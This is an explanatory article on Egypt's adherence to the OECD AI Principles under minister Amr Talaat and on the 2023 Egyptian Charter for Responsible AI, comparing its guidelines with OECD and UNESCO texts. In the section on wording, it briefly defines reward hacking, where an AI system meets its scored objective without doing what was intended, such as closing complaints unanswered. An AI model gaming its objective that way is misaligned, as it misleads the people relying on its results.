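# Amr Talaat on Responsible AI and the Egyptian Charter for Responsible AI

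## How Egypt came to adhere to the OECD AI Principles in 2021

Amr Talaat was Egypt's Minister of Communications and Information Technology from June 2018 to February 2026. He also chaired the National Council for Artificial Intelligence, which writes the country's AI strategy. Under him, Egypt adhered in March 2021 to the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries to which Egypt does not belong. Two years later, the Council issued the Egyptian Charter for Responsible AI, its own set of national guidelines.

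Talaat studied engineering at Cairo University and took a master's degree in computer science at the Illinois Institute of Technology, according to the Wilson Center's speaker profile *Amr Talaat*. He joined IBM's Egyptian company in 1988, became its general manager in May 2010 and entered the government on 14 June 2018 as head of the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT). Raafat Hindi replaced him in the cabinet reshuffle of 11 February 2026, Ahram Online reported in *El-Sisi swears in 23 cabinet members in wide-ranging Egyptian gov't reshuffle* (2026).

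### The Council and the national AI strategy

The Egyptian Cabinet approved the creation of the National Council for Artificial Intelligence on 21 November 2019. The communications minister chairs the Council, whose members include government and private-sector representatives and independent experts. The Council's *Egypt National AI Strategy* (2021) lists the Council's duties as drafting the strategy and following up on it, setting priorities for the use of AI, recommending policy and reviewing international agreements on AI. As communications minister, Talaat therefore led both the ministry that represented Egypt in the OECD's work on digital policy and the council that reviewed Egypt's international AI agreements.

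The strategy has two aims: to use AI for Egypt's development goals, and to make Egypt an active voice on AI among African and Arab countries and internationally. The four pillars of its first edition were AI in government, AI for development, training, and international activities. In that edition, the Council also promised to write guidelines for AI practitioners and companies, which it already called the Egyptian Charter for Responsible AI.

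Sources disagree about whether this first edition appeared in 2019 or 2021. The *Artificial Intelligence Review of Egypt* (OECD, 2024) called it the 2019 strategy, while the International Science Council (2026) put the launch in 2021. The OECD's online database of AI policies, *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator*, lists 2019 as the first edition's start year, but its entry on the second edition mentions a simpler version "launched in 2021".

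The document is better dated to 2021 than to 2019, when work on it began. MCIT and the Ministry of Higher Education did the groundwork in 2019, the year the Cabinet approved the Council. The Council's technical committee then wrote the current text. It cannot have finished before late 2020, because the text includes publication counts from November of that year. ESCWA, a United Nations regional commission, dates the document to January 2021 in *Egypt National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2021). In July 2021, Talaat announced a government website with the full text in Arabic and English.

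President Abdel Fattah El-Sisi launched the second edition in January 2025. It runs to 2030 and has six pillars: governance, technology, data, infrastructure, ecosystem and talent. Its targets include 30,000 AI professionals and more than 250 AI start-ups. A third document may follow, since the planning minister announced in September 2026, seven months after Talaat left office, that Egypt had begun work with the OECD on a national AI strategy, according to Business Today Egypt's *Egypt works with OECD on five-year national AI strategy* (2026). Middle East AI News wrote in *Egypt developing AI strategy in cooperation* that it was unclear how that work relates to the edition already in force.

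### The ten principles

The OECD's governing body adopted the principles on 22 May 2019 as part of the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Five of the ten principles are values for AI systems. They apply to all "AI actors", the OECD's term for the organisations and individuals who play an active part in an AI system's lifecycle, from design to retirement. The table summarises the current text and shows in a separate column the additions that OECD ministers approved on 3 May 2024. The separation matters when comparing the principles with the Egyptian Charter, which dates from 2023 and whose drafters had only the earlier wording.

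| Value | What AI actors should do | What the 2024 update added or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Steer AI towards good outcomes for people and the planet: enhance human abilities and creativity, include underrepresented groups, reduce economic, social and gender inequality, protect nature | An explicit mention of environmental sustainability |
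| Human-centred values and fairness | Respect human rights, equality, dignity, personal autonomy, privacy and labour rights throughout a system's life, with safeguards such as human oversight | A longer title that names the rule of law, human rights, democratic values and privacy; new text on disinformation, misuse and use outside the intended purpose |
| Transparency and explainability | Let people know when they are dealing with an AI system; where feasible, explain in plain language the data and logic behind an output; give those whom an output harms the information to challenge it | A clearer account of the information that AI actors owe |
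| Robustness, security and safety | Make systems that work properly, without unreasonable risk, in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions | Means for people to override, repair or retire a system that risks undue harm; protection of the integrity of information |
| Accountability | Answer for a system's proper functioning and for the other four values, according to one's role; keep data, processes and decisions traceable; manage risk at every phase | Fuller text on traceability and risk management, which the OECD moved here; responsible business conduct, including work with suppliers and users |

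The other five principles are recommendations to governments. They should invest in AI research and development, and foster the data, computing power and networks that AI depends on. They should shape policy so that developers can test systems in controlled conditions and then deploy them. They should train workers and support those who lose jobs to AI. They should also co-operate across borders, including on technical standards. In 2024 the OECD added a call for countries to make their AI rules work together, because so many countries had written them.

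A smaller revision in November 2023 changed the definition of an AI system. Egypt's 2021 strategy had borrowed the earlier definition, in which a system makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The current definition also covers implicit objectives and includes producing content, so it clearly applies to generative AI.

### What adherence means

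Adherence is a government's formal political commitment to an OECD Recommendation, which non-member countries can also make. Unlike OECD Decisions, which legally bind member states, Recommendations carry only an expectation that adherents "will do their best to implement them". By adhering, Egypt committed to promoting and implementing the five values and following the five recommendations in its own policies and its dealings with other countries. It did not become a member of the OECD, accept a deadline or promise an AI law. The Recommendation has no penalties, inspections or complaints procedure, and the 2024 update did not add any.

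Twice a year the OECD invites officials in some 70 jurisdictions to report their AI policies in a structured survey, and it publishes the answers in its database. In a report to its governing body on the first five years of the Recommendation, the OECD (2024) called this survey the main tool for tracking progress at national level. By January 2024 the adherents and the European Union had reported 850 initiatives. That figure measures how much governments say they are doing, and it is poor evidence of whether any particular AI system is fair or safe.

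In October 2021 Egypt signed a three-year programme with the OECD to bring its policies closer to OECD standards. Under that programme, OECD staff later examined Egypt's record on each principle, a closer review than the survey provides.

### The adherence of March 2021

In May 2019, the OECD's then 36 members and Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania were the first to sign up to the OECD AI Principles (AIhub, 2019). Egypt followed in March 2021, according to the OECD's review.

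Egyptian officials have since described their country as the first Arab and African one to adhere, and the OECD has repeated the phrase. The lists of adherents support this claim. No OECD member is an Arab or African state, and neither were any of the six non-members that adhered in 2019. By December 2023 the non-members on the list were Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. Egypt is no longer the only Arab adherent, because Saudi Arabia has also joined, according to Alriyadh Daily's *Kingdom Joins OECD Recommendation on AI, First International Standard in Field*.

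Egypt also translated the Recommendation into Arabic. Mohamed Alaa El-Din wrote in *Egypt partakes in drafting OECD Recommendations on AI*, a short newspaper report, that the translation was meant to give the Recommendation "a regional dimension" and strengthen Egypt's part in the OECD's discussions. By then Egypt was leading AI working groups in both the African Union and the Arab League, so it had an obvious use for an Arabic text.

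Talaat's adviser on AI, Golestan (Sally) Radwan, and her colleague Samar Sobeih gave the fullest statement of Egypt's reasons in *Egypt's AI strategy is more about development than AI* (2021). They recalled that officials had first asked whether a developing country with many labour-intensive industries needed an AI strategy or should protect itself from the technology. The officials decided that AI would come regardless, and rather than wait for others to impose it, they "wanted to be part of the conversation from the beginning". Egypt could offer the view of a developing, Arab and African country in exchange for access to international debates on work and economic policy. The officials also wanted international organisations to help carry out policies, not only suggest new ones.

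Radwan was blunter in *Worldwide harmonisation AI can harm regional values*, an interview with the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch research institute. She worried that multinationals sell AI products in the region without studying local needs and often without training them on local data, so the products are in many cases "just plain wrong and damaging". She also feared that too much harmonisation would erode religious and family values. On this account, Egypt joined international rule-making partly to protect itself, since a country that takes part can insist on exceptions and local adaptation. She was speaking mainly of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, which was then negotiating its own recommendation on AI ethics, but the argument largely applies to the OECD too.

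Talaat tended to speak of Egypt's standing. When he launched the AI website in July 2021, he presented it as a way to promote Egypt's "leading role as an international actor" in AI, as Alaa El-Din put it in *Egypt's CIT Minister launches AI platform under National Council for Artificial Intelligence*. The same article listed the OECD adherence among the steps that had raised the country's international position. At an OECD ministerial conference in December 2022, he instead stressed joint work, saying that Egypt was drawing up regional AI policies with the OECD, UNESCO and its Arab and African partners (*Gov 'assiduous' in AI strategy*, Egyptian Gazette, 2022).

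The OECD's review also describes MCIT's adherence to international principles as part of an approach meant to attract domestic and foreign investment while the Egyptian AI industry is still young. A non-binding commitment suits that purpose well because it is easy to make and lets investors see which rules a government favours.

Egypt was involved in the OECD's digital policy work before it adhered to the AI Principles in 2021. Its Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT) had represented the country on the OECD's committee for digital policy since 2008, according to the ministry's *Egypt partakes in OECD CDEP MSG meeting* (2016). By 2016 Egypt was the only developing country in the steering group that prepared the committee's ministerial meeting.

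### The claim that Egypt helped draft the Recommendation

Egyptian sources credit the country with a part in writing the Recommendation, but they differ on how large that part was. Alaa El-Din reported that MCIT had "participated in drafting" it. When the Charter came out in 2023, the website Egypt Innovate wrote of "a significant role". In the introduction to the Charter, Egypt's National Council for Artificial Intelligence (2023) claimed "a leading role in drafting several of the ethics guidelines" of the OECD, UNESCO, the G20 and other bodies.

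An OECD expert group of more than 50 people met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 to work on the AI Principles. The OECD's digital policy committee turned the group's output into a draft Recommendation, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the draft in mid-March 2019. The OECD adopted the Recommendation in May. Talaat had then been minister for less than a year, and Egypt's AI council did not yet exist.

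Egypt adhered to the OECD AI Principles without having had a seat in the expert group that helped write them. The OECD's *List of participants in the OECD Expert Group on AI* includes no Egyptian delegation, ministry or institution, although non-members could take part. Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates all had people in the group. The Emirates, whose AI ministry hosted one of the group's meetings, helped write the principles but had still not adhered to them at the end of 2023.

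The remaining possibility is that Egypt contributed through the committee, where delegates from partner countries sit beside those of the members, according to the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024). MCIT had been attending for a decade, so an Egyptian delegate may well have commented on the draft in early 2019, which would make the modest version of the claim true. But neither the newspaper report nor the Charter names a delegate, a meeting or a passage of the text, and the OECD's own history of the drafting does not credit Egypt.

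Egyptian officials may also have had later work in mind. In February 2020, nine months after the adoption, the OECD convened a new network of experts called ONE AI. Its task, according to the OECD's *Overview and agenda* (2020) for the first meeting, was to advise on good practice in implementing the principles. Radwan was a member. The Charter's introduction places Egypt's drafting work within an effort that began "over 2 years" earlier with the launch of the national strategy. That timing fits ONE AI far better than the expert group of 2018. The Council cannot have meant the two revisions of the Recommendation, because both came after the Charter.

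The claim is better supported for UNESCO, since Radwan was one of the 24 experts who prepared its recommendation. For the OECD text of 2019, the evidence supports only the claim that Egypt had a seat on the committee, and "leading" is very hard to justify given the participant list. It is not known whether Egypt's delegates changed any of the wording.

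## What the 2023 Charter for Responsible AI says

Egypt's National Council for Artificial Intelligence adopted the Egyptian Charter for Responsible AI on 19 April 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Egyptian Charter for Responsible Artificial Intelligence, including design requirements*. The council announced the charter at its seventh meeting, which Talaat chaired. Arab Finance's *Egypt launches Charter for Responsible AI* (2023) dates MCIT's statement on the launch to 20 April.

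The Council wrote in the introduction that most international recommendations on AI were non-binding and "quite generic", so each country had to turn them into policies that its own decision-makers could act on. It drew on texts from the OECD, UNESCO, the World Health Organization, the engineering association IEEE and the EU, and on guidelines from countries such as Singapore and Australia. The charter is five pages long in English and seven in Arabic.

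The Charter has two stated purposes. The first is to serve as a "soft launch" that makes people aware of the ethical questions and encourages citizens to "expect and demand the best" from AI. The second is to signal to investors, and to the organisations that rank countries on AI, that Egypt is ready to follow responsible practices. Egypt Innovate's launch announcement, *Egypt launches responsible AI charter*, says the hoped-for result is more investment and a better place in the rankings.

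The Charter is soft law, with no penalties and no complaints body, perhaps partly because publication alone could largely achieve both purposes. Existing laws remain binding, and one guideline is a reminder that laws on consumer protection, personal data and cybercrime apply at every stage of an AI system's life. The Council also promised to review the text every year.

### Twenty-nine guidelines under five values

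The Charter has 13 General Guidelines, which apply to everyone involved with AI, and 16 Implementation Guidelines, which are more technical and mainly concern organisations that develop, deploy or manage AI systems. The Council tagged each guideline with the value it considered most relevant.

| Value | General | Implementation | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 3 | 7 | Egyptian law, certification, legal responsibility, pilots, qualified developers, domain experts, researchers' access to data, impact assessment, a shared government AI platform, MCIT supervision |
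| Fairness | 3 | 4 | Vulnerable groups, challenges to outcomes, response to unauthorised use, work with beneficiaries, language and culture, data drift, foreign products |
| Security and safety | 1 | 4 | Final human determination, robustness, sensitive uses, risk management, consent and data protection |
| Human-centredness | 4 | 0 | Citizens' well-being, jobs, military AI, start-ups |
| Transparency and explainability | 2 | 1 | The right to know, public education, explainable models |

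Accountability has the most guidelines, but the tags are a poor indicator of the Council's priorities. For example, the guideline on challenging outcomes is tagged as fairness, although the OECD treats the subject as part of transparency. The ten accountability guidelines also don't cover traceability, which in the OECD's text means keeping track of data, processes and decisions so that someone can later analyse a system's results. This is a serious omission because it is hard to challenge a decision without being able to reconstruct how it was made.

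The Council also published the Charter in Arabic, as *الميثاق المصري للذكاء الاصطناعي المسؤول* (2023). The two versions have the same guidelines and tags but differ in several details, and neither has a clause on which version prevails. For example, the "soft launch" in the English version is a "trial launch" in the Arabic.

### Rights and human control

Under the Charter, end-users have a "fundamental right to know" when they are dealing with an AI system rather than a person, for example when they phone an automated call centre. The Council calls nothing else in the guidelines a "right". Because this right belongs to end-users, it does not clearly protect a job applicant whose CV an employer feeds into a screening program. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), one of the Charter's sources, says people should also be able to refuse to deal with an AI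 system and ask for a human.

Under the guideline on challenging outcomes, anyone adversely affected by an AI system should be able to contest the result, using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. In the English version, the Council called for "appropriate mechanisms" to make this possible, while the Arabic version says only that people should be allowed to challenge results. In both versions, it is unclear who would hear a challenge, how quickly they would have to answer and what they could order.

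Under the Charter, responsibility for an AI system must always lie with "natural or legal persons", meaning human beings or organisations such as companies. The system should not receive legal personality, the status that lets a company sign contracts and answer for itself in court. A bank therefore could not avoid responsibility for an unfair loan refusal by blaming its software. The Charter does not settle how to divide the blame among the bank, the software's developer and whoever supplied the data.

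The Council called its rule on human control "Final Human Determination". Under this rule, humans are "in charge of making decisions" and can modify, stop or retire an AI system, and the system's owner chooses who has that power. The rule does not make clear whether a human must approve each decision or only be able to switch the system off. The Arabic text better supports requiring approval of each decision, because it opens by stating more plainly that the final decision is always a human one. For a system that makes thousands of decisions a day, the two readings would lead to very different staffing and costs.

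Regulators in each sector are to introduce certification, or something similar, to ensure that AI systems are safe, transparent and reliable. The Council did not name the regulators or set a date. It did not require certification before sale, so a company could sell an uncertified system without breaching the guideline.

### Jobs, foreign products and government projects

The charter says AI systems "should not be designed to primarily replace human labor", except where the work is dangerous. Because this covers only systems designed primarily for that purpose, a company that replaces half its call-centre staff with a chatbot can present the chatbot as a way to shorten waiting times, with the job losses as a side effect. The system's owner should then help the displaced workers with training, support and access to new jobs, but the Council did not specify how much help or for how long. In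 government projects, potential job losses count as one cost among several, so an agency could still approve a project that eliminates jobs.

Foreign companies that want to sell AI products in Egypt must follow the Charter, train their models on local data and test them before release. They must also respect local customs and religious and social norms. This guideline addresses a complaint by Talaat's adviser, Golestan Radwan, that multinationals sell systems in the region without adapting them. Requiring local data is sensible because a model that has never processed Egyptian Arabic may well fail on it. The requirement to respect local norms is much vaguer. The Charter does not list the norms or name anyone to interpret them, so a company cannot know in advance whether a chatbot's answer on religion would breach the guideline. An Egyptian company that builds its product on a foreign model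 does not have to meet either requirement.

The Council wanted to prioritize AI systems that support start-ups and small businesses. But it also reserved the development of working AI systems for "qualified entities with proven experience", and new companies usually lack that experience.

In the English version of the Charter, MCIT should commission and supervise government AI projects, while in the Arabic version it only supervises them. The power to commission would let MCIT decide which AI projects the health or agriculture ministry could start. Egypt Innovate's English summary mentioned only supervision, so the Arabic probably reflects what the Council intended. MCIT also reports periodically to the Council on the projects. Under Talaat, this meant that the ministry he headed reported on its own supervision to a council he chaired, and the Charter gives no outside body a role in this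 process.

### How the wording compares with the OECD and UNESCO texts

The charter copies some of the OECD's 2019 wording almost exactly. Both texts offer people who challenge an outcome "plain and easy-to-understand information on the factors, and the logic" behind it. Both also list the same risks that developers should manage: privacy, digital security, safety and bias.

The guideline on robustness repeats the OECD's requirement that systems work properly in normal use, misuse and other adverse conditions, but the English version adds "reward hacking", in which an AI system scores well on its stated objective without doing what its designers intended. For instance, a system scored on how quickly it closes complaints might close them without answering them. The addition was forward-looking for a government document in 2023, but the term does not appear in the Arabic version.

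The Council kept the OECD's wording about training and support for displaced workers. The OECD addressed this recommendation to governments, but the Charter assigns the task to the system's owner, public or private, which on paper gives employers more responsibility. The Council also dropped the OECD's reference to social dialogue, which usually means talks between governments, employers and unions.

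In 2023, the Charter gave people the power to modify, stop or retire any AI system, a year before the OECD added a clause on overriding, repairing or retiring harmful systems. In 2019, the OECD had asked only for safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination".

Some guidelines have no counterpart in the OECD's values. In its review of Egypt, the OECD highlighted two of these: the rule on local customs and the call for developers to work with the people who will benefit from a system. The Arabic version is stronger on the second, since it calls for beneficiaries' representatives to be on the development team. The guideline on military AI also goes beyond the OECD text, but only modestly, since it supports international efforts to write guidelines for responsible military use and sets no limits on Egypt's own armed forces.

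The largest difference is that the OECD's second value begins with respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, while neither version of the Charter uses the terms "human rights" or "democratic values". Neither version mentions facial recognition or the surveillance of people. The law firm Hogan Lovells nevertheless lists human rights among the Charter's principles, as does Aliah Yacoub in *The new ‘Egyptian Charter for Responsible AI’*, a post for the AI company Synapse Analytics. Yacoub also counts six principles, but the Charter has five.

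A comparison with UNESCO's text, from which the drafters took whole phrases, makes the omission more striking. References to rights or surveillance are missing at four points where the two documents cover the same ground:

- **Human control.** UNESCO called for final human determination in life-and-death or irreversible decisions, and added that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The Council extended human determination to all AI systems but left out the sentence on surveillance.
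- **Local customs.** UNESCO asked governments to consider local customs and religious traditions while recognising "the precedence and universality of human rights". The Charter has no such condition.
- **Public education.** UNESCO's awareness programmes would cover the effects of AI on human rights, including children's rights. The Charter's would cover types of machine learning and their opportunities and challenges.
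- **Impact assessment.** UNESCO wanted assessments to identify effects on human rights. The Charter's assessment has no question about them.

One such omission could be for brevity, but four are more likely to be deliberate. The Charter still protects some of the same interests through its guidelines on consent, privacy and harm to vulnerable groups. Egypt also still adheres to the OECD Recommendation, which includes a commitment to human rights. But a police force planning to install facial recognition cameras could complete the Charter's impact assessment without considering their effects on privacy or freedom of assembly, unless it chose to raise those effects under the general question about social impact.

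### A worked example: screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy that can lead to blindness. According to the OECD's review, MCIT's Applied Innovation Centre has developed an AI application to screen for it and was preparing a programme for one million people. To see how the Charter would work in practice, suppose the health ministry wants similar software for clinics that have no eye specialist. The software would examine photographs of patients' retinas and refer anyone with signs of damage to a hospital.

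Before it starts, the ministry must carry out an impact assessment, which has seven questions:

1. **Is AI the best way to solve the problem?** The ministry would have to consider cheaper, faster or more reliable options, such as training nurses to read the photographs.
2. **Is there enough good data?** The developers would need many retinal photographs, each with a reliable diagnosis.
3. **Does the underlying process work?** If patients already wait months for treatment, faster screening will lengthen the queue. The Council warned that AI amplifies the problems of a broken process.
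4. **What is the financial impact?** This includes the cost of the project and indirect effects such as job losses among staff who now read the photographs.
5. **What is the social impact?** Early treatment would save some people's sight, while false alarms would send others on needless trips to hospital.
6. **What is the environmental impact?** The ministry might count the electricity and equipment that the system needs.
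7. **Is the data diverse enough?** The Council used healthcare as its own example here, asking for data from different ethnicities, genders, age groups and medical conditions. Photographs from a single Cairo hospital might not be enough.

The ministry must use the answers to compare the project with a solution without AI, and the project can go ahead only if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. This test is useful because it rules out projects whose main attraction is that they use AI. But the Charter has no method for weighing saved sight against money or lost jobs. It also doesn't specify who carries out the assessment or approves the project, or require the ministry to publish the results. UNESCO, by contrast, recommended external review and, where appropriate, openness to the public.

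The developers would also need permission to use the photographs. The Charter requires express written consent from the "data owner" but does not define that term, so it is unclear whether the patient or the hospital must agree. "Sensitive or mission-critical" systems need additional protection, but as the OECD noted, the Charter does not define that phrase either. A system that screens for a cause of blindness would seem to qualify, but the ministry could argue otherwise.

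Under the Charter, a ministry should "ideally" run a pilot next. Each project sets its own specific success criteria, which the system must meet before the ministry expands it. The ministry therefore cannot expand a system that fails its pilot, but it can skip the pilot without breaking a requirement.

The developers may then have to choose between accuracy and explainability, which is how well people can understand how a model reaches its results. Suppose that 1,000 of the people screened have the disease. A simple model that doctors can follow finds 850 of them, while a more complex model finds 920 but gives doctors little explanation of its results. Under the Charter, developers should choose the simpler model when in doubt, provided that it meets "the minimum desired quality and accuracy". If the minimum is 80%, they should choose the simple model, even though it misses 70 more cases.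 If the minimum is 90%, only the complex model qualifies. The project's sponsors choose the minimum, because the Charter does not set one.

Once the system is in use, the ministry must monitor it for data drift, a change over time in the data that a system receives, which can make its results less accurate. New cameras with different colours or resolution, or an influx of younger patients, could cause drift. If drift occurs, the ministry must review the quality of the data and, if necessary, change the model. Monitoring must be regular, but the Charter does not specify how often, or set a level of error at which the clinics must stop using the software.

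If the software misses a patient's disease, the patient should be able to challenge the result, but the Charter does not create a right to compensation or an office to receive the complaint. If the health ministry ignored the guidelines, MCIT could report this to the Council, but the Charter gives no one the power to suspend the project or fine those responsible.

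## What Talaat has said about AI's benefits and risks

A council chaired by Talaat issued the Charter, so it is weak evidence of his own views on AI. His speeches and interviews are better evidence, although few of his exact words on the subject are available. Newspapers, universities and event organisers mostly paraphrased him, and some of their reports read like ministry press releases. The main exception is an interview with EnterpriseAM, an Egyptian business news service, which published edited excerpts of his answers in two parts on 26 and 27 November 2025.

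| Date | Occasion | Audience | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 August 2020 | UNESCO's online consultation on its draft AI ethics recommendation | More than 30 experts from Arab states | Paraphrase |
| February 2024 | World Governments Summit, Dubai | Ministers, officials, technology executives | Programme only |
| 20 April 2024 | Close of a data science conference, Egypt University of Informatics | AI and data specialists | Paraphrase |
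| September 2024 | Session on digital development, UN headquarters, New York | Ministers, companies, international organisations | Paraphrase |
| February 2025 | Ministerial meeting of the Global Partnership on AI, Paris | Ministers and senior officials | Paraphrase |
| Early 2025 | UNESCO consultation on Egypt's readiness for AI | Officials, companies, academics, civil society | Paraphrase |
| April 2025 | Close of the second data science conference | Specialists, officials, entrepreneurs | Paraphrase |
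| April 2025 | "Machines Can See" summit, Dubai | Ministers, technology companies, researchers | Paraphrase |
| 2025 | Forum on AI start-ups, Giza | Start-ups, investors, large companies | Paraphrase |
| 8 May 2025 | UN University conversation, Tokyo | Registered public | Announcement only |
| 27 August 2025 | First Arab Forum on AI | A forum held with the Arab League | Paraphrase |
| November 2025 | EnterpriseAM interview | Business readers | His own words, edited |

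Talaat must have given the first speech on 10 August 2020. India Education Diary's *The draft text of the UNESCO Recommendation* (2020) dates the consultation to 10 and 11 August, and Egypt Today's *Egypt takes great steps to implement its artificial intelligence strategy* (2020) covered his opening remarks in the early hours of 11 August.

No reports of Talaat's remarks at two of the most relevant events have come to light in English or Arabic. World Governments Summit's *H.E. Dr. Amr Talaat* lists him in three sessions. One was titled "Brutally Honest: Are Arab Governments Anywhere Near AI?", and another was a roundtable on responsible AI with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The third was a panel on 12 February 2024, for which the organisers asked how governments should weigh inclusion against competitiveness, according to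 World Governments Summit's *How Can Governments Drive Tech Progress While Ensuring Citizen Adoption?* (2024).

Our source for the Tokyo event is an announcement, UNU's *Aligning Intelligence with Purpose* (2025). Its description of an Egyptian vision "rooted in human-centric governance" is the university's wording, so it is not evidence of what Talaat said. He probably appeared at the event, since Amwal Al Ghad's *Egypt, Japan discuss ICT cooperation, AI strategy alignment* (2025) reports that he was in the city for a technology fair and discussed AI with a Japanese minister.

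### AI as a tool for development

Talaat mostly presented AI as a way to solve the practical problems of a developing country. In August 2020 his examples were machine translation, early detection of diabetic eye disease and a system to calculate how much irrigation water farms need, according to Intelligent CIO. In *CIT Minister Amr Talaat on how AI is shaking up the economy* (2025), he told EnterpriseAM that the ministry's Applied Innovation Centre had built a speech-to-text program that is more than 96% accurate and that the justice sector now uses. He said the centre had also built software to detect diabetic eye disease, breast cancer and glaucoma.

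At the Arab forum in August 2025, Talaat described a remote hearing platform for criminal courts that uses the speech-to-text technology. He also said an Egyptian system detects women's tumours with 90% accuracy, according to Amwal Al Ghad's *Egypt Proposes Arab AI Council to Strengthen Regional Cooperation* (2025).

These accuracy figures are poor evidence that the systems are safe. If the 96% refers to words, the transcript of a 10,000-word hearing could contain up to 400 mistakes, and even one in a witness's account might matter. The tumour figure does not separate missed cancers from false alarms. If ten of 1,000 women had cancer, a program that declared everyone healthy would be 99% accurate but would miss all ten cancers. Talaat does not discuss errors or who checks the results in either report, although the Charter's rule on final human determination covers both systems.

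### Data, privacy and "neutrality"

At UNESCO's readiness consultation in early 2025, Talaat called data the foundation of AI. He wanted to protect citizens' privacy without restricting AI systems' ability to innovate, according to Daily News Egypt's *Egypt hosts AI Readiness Assessment Methodology consultation*.

Talaat told the data science conference in April 2024 that decades of digital government had left Egypt with an enormous amount of data, the Arabic-language magazine *كمبيونت* reported that June. He said the challenge was to protect privacy, regulate the exchange of data and use it for forecasts and decisions. He offered the start-ups and investors in Giza a framework that would give private companies more data for building AI while keeping that data private, according to the newspaper Almessa.

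None of the reports includes an explanation from Talaat of how to strike this balance, which is difficult in practice. A hospital can remove names from its records, for example, but someone may still recognise a patient from an age, a village and a rare disease. The Charter also requires consent from "data owners", and citizens whose records the state collected years ago for other purposes are unlikely to have agreed to their use in AI. If those citizens are the owners, much of the wealth of data that Talaat described cannot be used, but if the owner is the agency that holds the records, the rule gives citizens little protection.

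In the interview, Talaat instead cited Egypt's data protection law, a Data Protection Center and talks with "major public and private firms" about how they store, transfer and disclose personal data.

Reports of Talaat's remarks on fairness mostly use the term "data neutrality", a literal translation of the Arabic *حيادية البيانات*. Eleqtisade News reported that in his UNESCO speech he called for a framework that guarantees the citizen's rights to neutral data, protection of personal data and controls on data exchange. The English report lists the same three items but omits the word "rights". The Arabic version is stronger because it treats fairness as something the state owes to citizens.

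Neither report defines neutrality. It most likely means data that does not favour one group over another, which is only part of fairness. A bank could train a model on perfectly balanced data and still use it unfairly, for instance by running its strictest checks only on applicants from poor districts. Business Today Egypt's *MCITMin affirms commitment to global AI governance* (2025) reports that Talaat, speaking in Paris, listed the broader problem of algorithmic bias among the challenges of AI, along with transparency and accountability.

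Talaat has said less about transparency. In 2020 he said that teaching civil servants to use AI would help ensure transparency, Intelligent CIO reported. That concerns the openness of government, not explaining how an AI system reaches a result. He does not mention the Charter's right to know when one is dealing with a machine in the reports. He came closest in April 2025, when he said that the public should understand AI's limitations and risks as well as its benefits, according to Egypt University of Informatics' *H.E.Dr. Amr Talaat s Witnesses the Closing of the Second Edition* (2025).

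### Jobs

Talaat discussed the risk to jobs more often than any other, though his emphasis varied. In April 2024 he told the data scientists that they should help dispel the fear of AI replacing people at work. In August 2025 he warned the Arab forum that rapid advances in AI required "proactive labour market policies", in Amwal Al Ghad's paraphrase. Three months later, EnterpriseAM asked him whether AI would destroy jobs, and his answer is the fullest statement of his view in his own words.

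"Every global company tells us that AI empowers humans, not replaces them," Talaat said. He said that some traditional jobs would disappear and others would emerge, but that the idea of AI "completely taking over" was exaggerated. He thought it equally wrong to believe that AI would have no effect on jobs. He predicted that "the need for humans will expand alongside AI", and cited as evidence Concentrix, an outsourcing company that had grown from 28,000 to 40,000 employees despite chatbots and generative AI.

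The evidence is weak. Companies that sell or use AI have an interest in calling it empowering, and Talaat repeated their assurance without offering supporting data. The Concentrix figures, for which he gave no dates, show that one employer grew by about 43%, but not how AI affected its need for staff. Egypt competes with other countries for outsourcing work, and in the same interview Talaat credited its success to cost, stability and skilled workers. A company can add jobs in Egypt by moving them from somewhere more expensive, even while AI reduces the number of people it needs per thousand calls. If that happened, the growth could stop once the software becomes cheaper than Egyptian staff.

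His remedy was training, and it hardly changed in seven years. In an early interview, Oxford Business Group's *Amr Talaat, Minister of Communications and Information Technology*, he was asked how labour can keep up with technology. He stressed skills, which he also saw as a way to attract investment. Daily News Egypt's *Egypt’s ICT Minister addresses digital divide, opportunities at UN Event* reports that he said in New York in September 2024 that Egypt aimed to train more than half a million people in digital skills that year. He said this was 125 times as many as six years before, which implies that about 4,000 people were trained then.

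Seven months later in Dubai, according to Alnafezah (2025), he gave the same target of 500,000 a year but described the increase as more than 25-fold, which suggests a starting point nearer 20,000. One figure may be a misprint, or the two may count different programmes. Both figures measure enrolment, which is a poor measure of success for a policy meant to keep people in work. A better measure would be how many trainees whose jobs AI had changed or eliminated found comparable work afterwards.

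The Charter's labour clause limits AI designed to replace people and calls on owners to help displaced workers, which is more demanding than anything Talaat said in these speeches. His statements are compatible with the clause, since a system that really empowers workers would satisfy it. But he did not mention the limit on design or the employer's responsibility. He spoke of training programmes, which the government largely runs and which Alnafezah described as free to trainees. The clause will rarely matter if his prediction is right, but if it is wrong, relying on public training would move the cost of displacement from the companies that save on wages to the state and the workers.

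At the Giza forum, Talaat's adviser Noha Adly said that the ministry's Applied Innovation Centre was developing an application to automate quality assurance in call centres, according to Almessa. People do this work, in the same industry that Talaat cited as evidence that AI creates jobs. The application would comply with the Charter if its main purpose were to check more calls than staff could manage, but would probably breach it if the purpose were to replace the staff. In her reported remarks, Adly did not specify the purpose.

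### The case for developing countries

In New York, Talaat argued that technological progress had widened economic gaps, a particular concern for developing nations. He has proposed several ways to narrow them in his speeches, but he never seems to have presented these as a single programme.

One demand was a say in the rules, though the evidence for it is indirect. In 2020 Talaat praised UNESCO for involving all regions "on an equal footing" in its work on AI ethics and for choosing experts from around the world, but he was complimenting the organisers. UNESCO's expert group had written a first draft in May 2020, before the consultation, so most of the Arab participants were reacting to an existing text. Egypt did have a voice in the drafting through Talaat's adviser Radwan.

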